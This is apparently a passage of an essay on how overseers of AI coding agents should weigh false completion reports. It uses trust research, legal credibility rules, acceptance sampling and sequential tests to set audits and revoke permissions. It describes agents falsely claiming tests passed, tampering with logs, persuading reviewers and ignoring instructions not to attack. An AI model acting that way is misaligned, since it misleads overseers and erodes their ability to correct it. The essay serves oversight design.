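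FORRT's catalogue entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* lists one attempt to replicate this work, marked as failed. The failure mostly concerned Muir and Moray's separate claim that trust in a new machine rests first on faith and only later on its dependability. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the milk pasteurising plant for 12 students and found that dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee still concluded that faults lower trust, but that their effect in this kind of task can be fairly small.

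The drop in trust may depend on whether people know why a machine fails. For *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students initially expected the aid to be reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they were told why the aid might err. That explanation also raised trust in unreliable aids. An overseer who hears that truncated test output confuses the agent may likewise trust it more, whether or not truncation caused the false reports.

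People also seem to hold mistakes against machines more than against other people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether their pay would depend on the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or a person. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. *Algorithm Aversion* attributes this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after both make the same mistake. An overseer considering replacing an agent with a contractor should therefore audit the contractor's reports too, since the agent's six false reports will probably look worse than six from a person.

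Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that this result is about how people react after seeing an algorithm err, although it is often taken to mean that people dislike algorithms in general. In their own experiments, people often preferred algorithmic judgement to human judgement. An overseer could easily start out too trusting and then become too suspicious after seeing an error.

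### How much more a failure should count

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured 75 people's trust in an automated aid after each of its successes and failures in a memory test. Participants looked at 150 pictures, then tried 40 times to pick out a picture they had seen from a pair. Each time, they made a first choice, saw the aid's suggestion, made a final choice, learned whether that choice was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

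| Participant's first choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

A wrong suggestion lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it in cases where the participant's own choices were the same. The differences were 0.66 and 0.62 standard deviations, which are medium-sized effects.

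A perfectly rational observer would also show this pattern, which psychologists call a negativity bias. In the beta calculation, if someone expects success with probability p, a failure should lower that expectation p ÷ (1 − p) times as much as a success raises it. For an aid that is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 4, so a ratio of 3 doesn't indicate overreaction. For an agent whose reports are true 95% of the time, the ratio is 19, so an overseer is right to feel that one false report outweighs a dozen true ones. Starting from Beta(1,19), one false report raises the estimated rate of false reports from 5% to 9.5%, while one true report lowers it only to about 4.8%.

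People are biased to the extent that they give failures more weight than the beta calculation does. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, estimated this bias from 39 people who each completed 100 trials steering four simulated drones and watching for threats. Their model modifies the beta calculation so that a success or a failure can count for more or less than one observation, with weights that differ from person to person. For most participants, a failure carried more weight than a success.

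More evidence doesn't correct the error that comes from giving false reports extra weight. Suppose an overseer counts each false report 2.5 times as heavily as each true one, the ratio Guo and Yang use in an illustration. If the agent is truthful in 95% of its reports, the overseer's trust will settle at 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 2.5), or about 88%. The overseer will keep expecting nearly 12% of reports to be false when the true figure is 5%.

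Guo and Yang also found that some participants' trust swung up and down throughout, while four participants almost always reported very low trust. An organisation's response to an audit could therefore depend on which manager reads it.

The memory test did reveal one clear error of judgement. When the aid was wrong but the participant's final answer was right anyway, trust fell by 3.7 points. When a participant who had been right switched to the aid's wrong answer, it fell by 5.0. Yang, Schemanske and Searle call this outcome bias, because the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. (Participants may also have resented being talked out of a right answer, which the experiment can't separate from the outcome.)

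Outcome bias matters for minor dishonesty because the harm is small by definition. Suppose an agent twice reports that tests passed without running them, and the code happens to work the first time but breaks a release the second time. An overseer who dismisses the first report and gets angry about the second is mostly reacting to luck, because both reports are equally good evidence about whether the agent's next claim will be true. The second report did more harm, though, so the overseer may reasonably protect releases better as a result.

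### Adjusting too little

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides the best evidence of underreaction. In the study, 240 people worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: finding grammar errors, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, and the order of the tasks varied from person to person. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

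To judge those estimates, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly each participant held their starting belief. Before each job, they asked what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. They used the replies to calculate how far each participant should move under Bayes' rule. Participants moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as they should have. That figure comes from the 3,430 updates for which the earlier replies were consistent enough to use, and looser criteria gave 0.47 to 0.49.

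In the worked case, the audit should have raised the overseer's estimate from 5% to 10%. An overseer who raised it by only half as much would estimate 7.5% and expect about 26 false claims among the 350 unaudited reports, instead of 35.

Participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one job to the next. Someone who finished a job rating the AI ten points higher began the next job rating it three or four points higher, although its accuracy on the two jobs was unrelated. Once Biswas and colleagues accounted for participants' impressions, the AI's accuracy on the earlier job made no difference. They treat any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict, since the assistant was the same each time. The danger for an overseer is carrying over an impression without checking whether the agent's record on the two tasks is similar.

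Initial estimates also varied a lot. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an estimate 8.4 points higher. Two reviewers two points apart on that scale would therefore start about 17 points apart, before seeing the agent do anything. If both then update at half speed, they could still disagree after reading the same reports.

### How people can both overreact and underreact

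The findings conflict partly because the experiments measured different things. Yang, Schemanske and Searle asked how much people trusted the aid, Biswas and colleagues asked for the chance that its next answer would be right, and Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to pick a forecaster. A choice is all or nothing, so a small change in belief can reverse it. Suppose an overseer expects 95% of reports to be true and lets the agent merge code only while that figure stays above 93%. One false report should lower it to 90.5%. An overseer who makes only half that adjustment ends up at 92.7% and still removes the permission. Someone who looked only at the permission might call that an overreaction.

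Biswas and colleagues showed participants the correct answer every time, so successes were as easy to see as failures. At work, people notice a false report that causes trouble but have no reason to think about a true one. If the overseer in the worked case started from Beta(1,19) and remembered the six false reports but forgot the 44 true ones, the estimated rate would jump from 5% to 7 ÷ 26, or about 27%. An overseer who moved only half that far would still reach 16%, well above the correct 10%. Overseers can therefore underreact to each false report and still overreact overall, because they overlook the true ones.

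Prior beliefs can make overseers overreact or underreact to new evidence. If an overseer has assumed that an agent never misreports anything, a single false report disproves that assumption and may leave the overseer with no other estimate to use. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' studies may have been in roughly this position, since they initially thought well of the aid. Biswas and colleagues' participants had to give a percentage before they began, so most had probably already allowed for some mistakes. But an overseer with a firm opinion, good or bad, may barely change it when the evidence changes.

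How much work checking takes affects whether overseers act on a change of belief. Participants who lost faith in Dietvorst and colleagues' algorithm could switch to the human forecaster without extra work. If an audit takes 20 minutes, an overseer who stops believing the agent's reports would need about 117 hours to check the other 350, and may well carry on merging the code. If a check takes one click, the same loss of confidence could lead the overseer to check everything.

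None of these experiments varied all four factors together, so the factors' relative importance is unknown. An overseer can still use the factors to guess whether it is overestimating or underestimating how often false reports happen. If it learns of them mainly through complaints, it is probably overestimating how often they happen in the reports people look at closely. If checking takes a lot of work and nothing has visibly gone wrong for months, it is more likely to be underestimating them.

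### How acceptable work reduces checking

Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Checking less is sensible up to a point, because an agent that misreports one job in a hundred needs less checking than one that misreports one in eight. It becomes complacency when overseers check less than the agent's record justifies.

People seem especially likely to overtrust reliable systems. Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, studied people using recommendation systems in two experiments, with 526 and 529 participants. Explanations and control settings, which designers often add to increase trust, could lead people to trust the system too much. Making the recommendations less reliable reduced this overtrust because people then used their own judgement more. An agent that makes an occasional obvious mistake may therefore get better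 supervision than one whose mistakes are rare and hard to see, though this isn't a reason to prefer a worse agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest body of data on how people supervise agents, drawn from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40%, a level reached after about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

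Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, since users who had simply stopped paying attention would probably not interrupt more often. But the agent requires approval for every action by default, so part of the change may just be users adjusting their settings. People who stay for hundreds of sessions are also likely to be the ones the agent works well for.

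The interruption figures are weaker evidence than they seem that users catch false reports. Users interrupt because of something they see while the agent is working. A false claim in the final summary appears after the agent has finished, and users have to open the log to catch it. Anthropic's data don't show how often anyone did that.

Human supervision was also less common on harder work. Among actions taken through Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. But Ryan Greenblatt saw agents oversell their work most on large and difficult jobs, so people may be checking least where false reports are most common.

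Users who approve an agent's actions may not have checked them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The 93% figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a careful user would also accept nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. It matters more whether the 7% that users refuse include the dangerous ones.

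Anthropic responded by having a classifier decide which actions to block. The classifier is itself a language model and, unlike a person, doesn't get bored. In tests it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic considers the classifier a big improvement for people who had been skipping approval altogether, but arguably worse for those who had been reviewing each action carefully.

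Overseers find it hard to notice their own complacency, because when they check less they find fewer problems. Suppose an agent's rate of false reports rises from 5% to 12%. An overseer who audits 50 reports a month has about a 0.2% chance of finding no false ones. If a long run of good work has persuaded the overseer to audit only five, that chance is 53%, and the overseer would likely take finding none as further proof that the agent needs little checking, even though it had got worse that month.

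### Whether the findings apply to dishonesty

The machines in these experiments made mistakes, but none of them misreported its own work. Muir and Moray's operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. A false work report may also reflect on integrity, and people may react to that quite differently. Many people would take one deliberate lie as proof that a programmer is willing to lie, whereas one bug is weak evidence about ability because skilled programmers also make mistakes. If overseers think about agents the same way, they will react more strongly to a suspected lie than the laboratory figures suggest, and perhaps more strongly than the evidence about agents supports.

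People may also mistake errors for dishonesty. At the end of the memory test, Yang, Schemanske and Searle gave participants a 12-item trust questionnaire, with items on whether the aid was deceptive and whether it had integrity. The aid had no way to deceive anyone, but its average trust score was 50.6 in the group where it was right 70% of the time and 64.9 in the group where it was right 90% of the time. The published scores combine all 12 items, so the items about reliability could explain the whole difference. It would still be worth testing whether people call a merely inaccurate machine deceptive, because an overseer who did so would respond to ordinary bugs as if they were lies.

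Biswas and colleagues' participants also learned the right answer immediately, whereas an overseer may discover a false report weeks later or never. The figure of 0.52 is therefore a poor guide to how much a real overseer will update. The memory test and drone experiments lasted about an hour at most, with only a small bonus at stake, so they can't show how a company behaves when a customer is waiting for a release.

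The errors in the laboratory studies also occurred at random, while an agent's false reports often share a cause. None of these studies tested whether people treat six false reports with the same cause as six independent pieces of evidence against the agent.

Outcome bias and complacency probably carry over best from errors to lies, because neither depends on why a report is false. Whether the agent was confused or lying, an overseer will be tempted to excuse a false claim that did no damage, and will feel that checking is pointless after a long run of acceptable work. The exact ratio between the effects of failures and successes on trust is much less likely to carry over.

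### Correcting the overseer's judgement

The easiest correction is to write down the expected rate of false reports, and its source, before opening any logs. In the worked case, six false reports in 50 would surprise an overseer who had written 5%, but not one who had written 12%. An overseer who waits until after the audit can too easily choose a figure that justifies the reaction they are already having. Hindsight makes this worse, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more likely than they would have thought beforehand. Writing down a figure also prevents the problems caused by an unstated expectation of perfection.

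The overseer should then audit reports at random and decide in advance how many to check. Besides the statistical reasons already given, random audits correct the overseer's memory by showing the 44 true reports alongside the six false ones. Setting the number in advance keeps the overseer from checking fewer after a run of good months. If the overseer wants to audit less, it should decide that between audits and give a reason, so that checking doesn't gradually stop.

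The person who counts incidents should not be the one who needs the work done. A project manager with a deadline has a motive to record a false completion claim as a misunderstanding. A reviewer who is praised for each false claim they find has the opposite motive, so the organisation should reward reviewers for accurate audits. In a very small team, two people can count the incidents on each other's projects. They can also occasionally classify the same ten reports to check whether they agree on what counts as a false claim.

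The reviewer should also classify each report before learning what damage it did, so that outcome bias can't affect the classification. Someone else can add the harm afterwards, since it matters to the decision about authority. It helps to read the log before the agent's summary, too, because an agent can talk a human reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier to prevent the same problem.

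An overseer can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding reports it knows to be false to the ones they review. If a reviewer catches seven of ten planted reports and six other false ones, this suggests that the sample contained eight or nine false reports besides the planted ones. The estimate is rough and assumes that the planted reports are about as hard to spot as the others. The overseer has to remove the planted reports before anyone acts on them.

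An overseer who tends to give up on agents too quickly may do better if they can fix the agents' output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A reviewer could similarly correct a false summary and send the unfinished step back, rather than accept the work as it is or abandon the agent. The reviewer still has to count the false report after correcting it, or there will be no record of it. Rodriguez's results also suggest that feeling in control can itself lead people to trust too much.

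Finally, the overseer should record the reason for every change in checking or permissions the same day. A useful entry might read: "The agent made six false completion claims in 50 random reports; we expected two or three. None did lasting harm. We removed its merge permission because a false test result can put broken code into the product." If the reason was instead a higher-risk project or a customer's complaint, the entry should say so. Anyone who reads several entries together can tell whether the overseer is responding to audits or to the most recent incident. A new manager can also see why the agent lost a permission, and whether the previous manager had evidence or was just annoyed.

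## Deciding how much authority to withdraw

In the worked case, the audit raised the estimated rate of the agent's false completion claims from 5% to 10%, and the estimated probability that it would commit serious misconduct if it had a real opportunity from 1% to 2%. Whether either increase justifies withdrawing authority depends on what the agent can do with each permission.

It is better to list an agent's permissions separately than to treat authority as a single level, because an overseer can then restrict dangerous work without restricting harmless work. The overseer should rank the permissions by how much harm each could do, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily the overseer could tell that something had gone wrong. Editing documentation is safe by all three measures, whereas sending payments is dangerous because the sums may be large, the money rarely comes back, and a payment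 to the wrong account can look like any other.

Many permissions are dangerous in only one respect, and the overseer can sometimes remove that danger without changing the agent's authority. For instance, if the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, an agent that deletes the wrong customers' records causes an afternoon of repair work instead of a permanent loss.

### A ladder of responses

An overseer can respond to false reports by auditing more of the agent's reports, requiring evidence with each one, requiring approval before certain actions, removing a permission, or suspending the agent. Each response is more disruptive than the one before, so the overseer should have a reason to think a milder one won't be enough.

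More auditing takes up the overseer's time but doesn't slow the agent. It finds falsehoods only after the agent has acted, so it suits reversible work.

Requiring evidence means that a claim of completion must come with the test output, the list of changed files or the record of the deployment. As with logs, the evidence should come from the software that runs the agent, not from the agent. Readers can then treat work as unfinished if the claim has no evidence attached. This helps less with claims like "I reviewed the design carefully", because a review may leave nothing to attach.

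An overseer can require a person or a separate classifier to approve an agent's actions before they take effect. This can prevent irreversible harm, which an audit can't. To limit approval fatigue, the overseer should require approval only for a few serious actions.

The overseer should remove a permission by revoking the password or key, because telling the agent to stop isn't enough. Claude Mythos 5, for example, sometimes attacked even when its notes included an instruction not to.

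Suspension stops all the agent's work. It makes sense when there is direct evidence of serious misconduct, or when the overseer can no longer rely on its own records because the agent has altered a log. The suspension has to cover every copy of the same configuration. The overseer should keep the logs and the exact configuration so that someone can test what went wrong.

Overseers needn't work through these responses in order, or apply the same one to everything an agent does. The same six overclaims might justify auditing the agent's bug fixes more often and immediately revoking its access to payments.

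### When a report is worth checking

Let p be the probability that a report is false and L the loss if nobody notices in time. Without a check, the overseer expects to lose p × L. A check costs c and catches a fraction d of false reports, so an overseer who checks expects to lose c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs $15 and catches 90% of false reports. At a false-report rate of 5%, a check is worth its cost if the possible loss is more than $15 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9), or about $333. At 10%, the threshold falls to about $167. The audit therefore changes the decision only for tasks with a possible loss between $167 and $333. A typo fix that could cost $50 still isn't worth checking, and the overseer should already have been checking a release that could cost $10,000.

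If 60 of the agent's 400 monthly tasks fall in that range, with an average possible loss of $250, checking them all costs $900 and prevents about $1,350 of losses. The net gain of $450 a month makes the checks worthwhile, but they are a modest response to a rate that has doubled.

The threshold also differs between tasks. It is $500 for a bug fix and about $83 for a large file review, based on the earlier estimates of 3.3% and 20%.

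Cheaper checks also lower the threshold. If software attaches the test output to each report, cutting the cost of a check to $3, the threshold at a 10% rate falls from $167 to $33, and the overseer can afford to check much more of the agent's work.

L should include only the loss that a check can still prevent. If the agent merges its own code as soon as it reports a pass, a check the next morning may come too late to stop an outage. The overseer also has to keep auditing a few low-value reports at random, even though they aren't worth checking individually under the rule. Otherwise it couldn't tell if the agent began to misreport them more often.

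### When a permission should go

Suppose the agent can send payments without approval, which saves the overseer $6,000 a year. An agent disposed to serious misconduct would have a 50% chance of misusing this permission during the year, and misuse would cost $1 million. If the probability that the agent has such a disposition is 1%, the expected loss is

0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

The permission is worth keeping, by a margin of $1,000. At 2% the expected loss is $10,000, so the overseer should remove it.

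A permission's break-even probability is its value divided by the product of the chance of misuse and the loss. Here that is $6,000 ÷ $500,000, or 1.2%. If a payment limit kept the loss to $100,000, the break-even probability would be 12%, and the permission would easily be worth keeping after this audit. If misuse could cost $5 million, the break-even probability would be 0.24%, and the agent should never have had the permission.

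An increase from 1% to 2% matters only for permissions whose break-even point lies between those two figures. Most everyday permissions have a much higher break-even point, and a careful overseer will already have withheld any with a lower one. A small update therefore leaves most of the agent's authority in place and removes only its riskiest remaining permissions.

The 2% figure rests on a judgement that dangerous agents are twice as likely as harmless ones to have a record like this. If they are only 1.1 times as likely, the expected loss is about $5,500 and the permission should stay. An overseer who can't choose between these estimates should still remove it, because the two expected losses average $7,750. Keeping it wrongly would cost $4,000, compared with about $500 for removing it unnecessarily.

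Requiring approval may be better than removing the permission. If approval costs $2,000 a year in staff time and catches 90% of misuse, the expected loss at 2% falls to $1,000, and the permission is still worth $3,000. Approval would have been worth more than unsupervised access even before the audit. But if tired reviewers catch only half of the misuse, the expected loss is $5,000, and the overseer would do better to remove the permission.

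With some invented losses, the responses for one coding agent might look like this:

| Permission | Possible loss | Can anyone undo it? | Ease of checking | Response to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit documentation | $20 | Yes, in minutes | Easy | None |
| Fix minor bugs | $250 | Yes, in hours | Fairly easy | Check every report |
| Merge its own code | $5,000 | Usually, after an outage | Easy with a test log | Remove, and let software merge code that passes |
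| Send payments | $1 million | Rarely | Hard | Remove, or require careful approval |

### The case for a sharp cut

This arithmetic depends on estimates, some of which come from the agent. An overseer may set the possible loss at $20 because the agent described a job as a small documentation change. False reports also make it harder for the overseer to find faulty code, so an overseer might cut the agent's authority well beyond what the known losses justify.

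The audit may also have missed some lies. Suppose audits catch only one false report in three, perhaps because the agent words its claims too vaguely for the logs to disprove. An observed rate of 12% would then mean a true rate of 36%. Even if the overseer checked everything, 24% of reports would be false and undetected. At $200 each, these would add an average cost of $48 per report, which could easily exceed what the work is worth. The overseer would have to find a better check or stop delegating the work. Undetected lies are probably the best argument for a sharp cut in authority, but only for work where falsehoods are hard to detect.

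Fixed rules also leave less room for excuses. An overseer might blame one false report on truncated output, another on an ambiguous instruction, and a third on a deadline. Each excuse may be reasonable, but an overseer who accepts them one at a time can let many false reports pass without responding.

Finally, sharp cuts to an agent's authority might influence its developer. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on quality control, notes that suppliers have a reason to improve when buyers send back bad batches. An agent learns nothing from losing a permission, but its developer may respond if enough customers cut back, though a single small customer has little influence.

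### How courts and security agencies treat past lies

The most extreme version of a sharp cut is the old legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"). In a 1980 ruling for the District of Columbia's appeals court, Judge Harris traced it to a rule that barred convicted felons from testifying. Perjury was a felony, so jurors who believed a witness had committed it had to disregard everything that witness said. Some American courts made this a mandatory jury instruction, but few did, and by 1980 only Georgia still applied it.

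The case before Harris concerned a man accused of trying to steal bed sheets from a department store. Two store detectives had contradicted each other about whether they had discussed the case before the trial. The defence wanted the judge to tell jurors that they could disregard all the testimony of a witness who had lied about something material. The trial judge refused. The appeals court agreed and abandoned the instruction for future trials. It reasoned that jurors could already believe all, part or none of what a witness said, and that the instruction might suggest that the judge thought somebody had lied. The court also quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called the stronger forms of the maxim "absolutely false as a maxim of life".

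The optional version of the maxim still appears in *Credibility of Witnesses* (2024), a jury instruction proposed for a New York criminal trial. It applies only if a witness intentionally lied about a material fact. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about using the maxim in immigration cases. In 2007, Judge Richard Posner dismissed it as "primitive psychology" and warned against treating innocent mistakes as proof that a witness is a liar. In 2013, another federal appeals court ruled that a judge who finds that an applicant lied about one claim may use that finding to support disbelieving another.

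Jurors can manage without the mandatory rule partly because they have other evidence to compare with the testimony. An overseer with good logs can check the agent's reports in the same way, and so has no reason to throw out the 44 true reports along with the six false ones. An overseer without logs has a better reason to distrust all of the agent's reports. Even the optional New York version of the rule might not apply to the six overclaims, because nobody has shown that the agent made them intentionally.

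Under the Supreme Court's Brady and Giglio decisions, American prosecutors must give the defence information that could discredit a police witness, such as a record of untruthfulness. Some district attorneys keep "Brady lists" of officers whose records make them unreliable witnesses, according to MuckRock's *FOI FYI*. The *Brady Giglio Policy* (2023) of the Cook County State's Attorney's Office requires prosecutors to ask police officers, lab analysts and other experts a series of questions to find out whether any discrediting information exists.

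Disclosing a witness's past lies lets whoever hears the testimony decide how much those lies should count. An overseer could do something similar by putting a line at the top of each of the agent's reports, such as "Auditors found false completion claims in 6 of this agent's last 50 reports". Adding the line takes almost no effort and warns colleagues who would otherwise never see the audit, but they may stop noticing it after a few weeks.

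In practice, disclosure can have much harsher effects. Abel (2015) writes in *Brady's Blind Spot* that officers with such records may lose their jobs and become unemployable. Moran (2022) also quotes legal scholars who found little or no uniformity in who goes on a list, for what conduct or for how long. Two officers who told similar lies could therefore be treated very differently, so an overseer has good reason to write down its own criteria.

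Rules on security clearances are closer to the overseer's problem, because they decide what someone may have access to in future. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (Security Executive Agent, 2017), which apply across the US government, require officials to consider the whole person and resolve any doubt in favour of national security. "A pattern of dishonesty or rule violations" may disqualify someone, but officials can excuse falsehoods that were minor or infrequent and are unlikely to recur, or that the person promptly corrected before anyone confronted them. Instead of refusing a clearance, officials can grant it with a warning, or make an exception if specific precautions would control the risk.

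The guidelines are stricter about lying to investigators, because the process relies on information from the applicants themselves. Refusing to answer questions truthfully will normally lead to an unfavourable decision. In a case that began in 2003, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals denied a clearance to a man with an excellent work record because he had made repeated false statements on security forms. In another case there, the judge didn't believe an applicant who said he had overlooked the word "ever" in a question about his past.

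Overseers rely on an agent's work report much as the government relies on those security forms, which supports sharp cuts in authority. But an overseer can check the report against the log, and the government has no comparable record of an applicant's life. The guidelines state that no amount of oversight can replace a person's integrity, but oversight can replace much of it for an agent fixing bugs. The strict standard makes more sense for permissions like sending payments and for agents that tamper with logs, because an audit depends on accurate logs.

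Refusing someone a clearance also does fairly little harm if other qualified people can do the job. But an overseer who resolves every doubt against an AI agent may have nothing better to replace it with.

### The case against a sharp cut

Sharp cuts in authority can cost more than the dishonesty they prevent. Suppose the agent does 400 tasks a month, each worth $40 more than if the overseer got it done another way. Suspending the agent then costs $16,000 a month. At a 10% rate, about 40 reports would be false, and at $100 each they would cost $4,000. The overseer already expected half of that cost before the audit.

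Suspension may be the wrong response even when false reports are expensive. If each one cost $1,000, they would cost $40,000 a month, far more than the $16,000 that the agent's work is worth, so the agent shouldn't continue unchecked. But checking all 400 reports at $15 each would cost $6,000 and reduce the losses to about $4,000. The total of $10,000 would be less than the value of the work. Suspension makes more sense if the checks miss too many false reports or the harm happens before anyone can check.

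A replacement may not be more honest. Misreporting rates differ a lot between available agents, so switching can help if the overseer has audited the alternative. But if comparable agents misreport 12% of the time, that is also the best estimate for the current agent, and replacing it gains nothing. The overseer would also lose what it had learned about which of the current agent's reports to check.

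Harsh penalties can also make people stop recording incidents. Criminal Legal News' *Why Brady Lists Still Don't Work* reports that some prosecutors, especially those who care mainly about convictions, don't think it is in their interest to list problem officers. Existing lists often don't follow an officer to a new jurisdiction. DLG Learning Center's *101* points out that prosecutors depend on police agencies to tell them about an officer's past untruthfulness. Those agencies may be reluctant to share it, and Abel describes officers and unions using lawsuits, legislation and political pressure to keep the files closed.

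Although an agent has no union to protect it, the team that uses it has deadlines to meet and so has a reason to avoid its suspension. If six false reports would suspend the agent, a reviewer on that team may record four of them as misunderstandings. The official rate would then be 4%, below the 5% the overseer expected, and the harsh rule would have hidden the problem it was meant to solve. No one seems to have measured how often this happens with AI agents. The experience with police is one more reason to have someone outside the team count the false reports.

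On balance, the six overclaims justify a sharp cut only in permissions that were already barely worth granting. Altering the log or lying in ways the audit couldn't detect would justify a much broader cut, even if the direct harm were small.

### Setting triggers in advance

An overseer can limit excuses without harsh penalties by deciding before an audit how to respond to each possible result. Factories do this through acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch and accepts or refuses the whole batch based on the result. The international standard is ISO 2859-1, now in its third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO, 2026). The previous edition (ISO, 1999) explicitly covered "data or records" and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so an overseer could reasonably treat a month of work reports as a batch. The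 standard applies separately to each producer and production process, and an overseer should likewise keep a separate record for each configuration of an agent.

In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a buyer who accepts a defect rate of 5% inspects 51 items from a batch of 500 and refuses the batch if six or more are defective. Batches with 5% defects pass about 96% of the time, and batches with 15% defects pass about 20% of the time. The agent in the worked case made six false reports in 50, so it would have narrowly failed under nearly the same rule.

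If a batch fails, the overseer could check the other 350 reports for $5,250. Assuming the checks find every false report and someone corrects it, an agent that misreports 5% of the time would require an average of 63 checks a month, and 4.2% of its reports would remain false. An agent that misreports 12% of the time would require an average of 248 checks and leave 4.6% false, so it would cost much more to supervise but do only slightly more damage.

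The standard also has switching rules, which make inspection stricter or more lenient as results accumulate. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives these figures:

| Current level | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 failures within 5 or fewer consecutive batches | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches pass | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | 5 batches fail | Discontinue inspection |
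| Normal | Switching score of at least 30 | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | 1 batch fails | Normal inspection |

Discontinuing inspection means the buyer stops accepting the product on the basis of samples. For an agent, this would mean suspending it or checking everything it does. The switching score measures sustained good quality. If the plan allows two or more defects, a batch adds 3 points when it would also have passed the next stricter limit; otherwise the score returns to zero. If the plan allows one defect or none, each accepted batch adds 2 points. An agent would therefore need 10 or 15 good batches in a row to qualify for reduced inspection, and one failure would end it.

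These rules rarely punish an agent for bad luck. With 50 audited reports a month and a limit of five false ones, an agent that misreports 5% of the time would take about 210 months, on average, to move to tightened inspection. One that misreports 12% of the time would take under four. If tightened inspection allowed only three false reports in 50, the second agent would usually reach discontinuation about six months later.

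Ten months is a long time to keep relying on a bad agent. *Attribute Sampling Plans* describes a quicker scheme, in which the buyer moves to tightened inspection after one failed batch and returns to normal inspection after one accepted batch. With samples of 20, normal inspection allows one defect and tightened inspection allows none. If an agent misreports 8% of the time, this scheme fails 72% of its batches over the long run, while normal inspection alone would fail 48%. If the agent misreports 2% of the time, the scheme fails about 8%.

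The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds skip-lot inspection, which lets a buyer leave some batches from a proven supplier uninspected. An overseer should be cautious about doing the same with an agent's work, since an update can suddenly change the agent. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) also reports that ISO's editors introduced several errors into the approved draft, so anyone copying figures from the new edition should check that they have a corrected version.

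The overseer has to follow whatever rules it chooses. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that the protections disappear when buyers ignore the switching rules. A manager could easily ignore them by deciding that one bad month doesn't count.

#### A test after every report

Abraham Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s, lets an overseer reassess an agent after each audited report instead of waiting for a full batch. The overseer picks an acceptable rate of false reports and an unacceptable one, say 5% and 15%. Each false report multiplies a running likelihood ratio by 0.15 ÷ 0.05, or 3, and each true one multiplies it by 0.85 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.895. The overseer also sets the tolerated chance of flagging an acceptable agent (5% here) and of clearing an unacceptable one (10%). The test flags the agent when the ratio reaches 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and clears it when the ratio falls to 0.10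 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105.

The engineering site Accendo Reliability presents the same test as two parallel lines. With these figures, after auditing k reports, the overseer flags the agent if at least 0.092k + 2.39 were false and clears it if at most 0.092k − 1.86 were. If the count falls between the lines, the overseer keeps auditing.

| False reports so far | Flag the agent if it has filed no more than | Clear the agent once it has filed at least |
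|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot flag yet | 21 audited reports |
| 1 | Cannot flag yet | 32 |
| 2 | Cannot flag yet | 42 |
| 3 | 6 audited reports | 53 |
| 4 | 17 | 64 |
| 5 | 28 | 75 |
| 6 | 39 | 86 |

In the worked case, the test would have flagged the agent by the 39th audited report if the sixth false report had come by then. If the test had not stopped earlier, six false reports in 50 would give a ratio of about 5.5, and the overseer would need to audit more reports. The batch rule fails the same record because it requires a decision after 50 reports and allows a higher risk of missing an agent with a 15% false-report rate. On average, the sequential test needs about 40 reports to reach a decision about an agent with a 5% rate and about 35 for one with a 15% rate. A fixed sample with similar error rates would need about 75.

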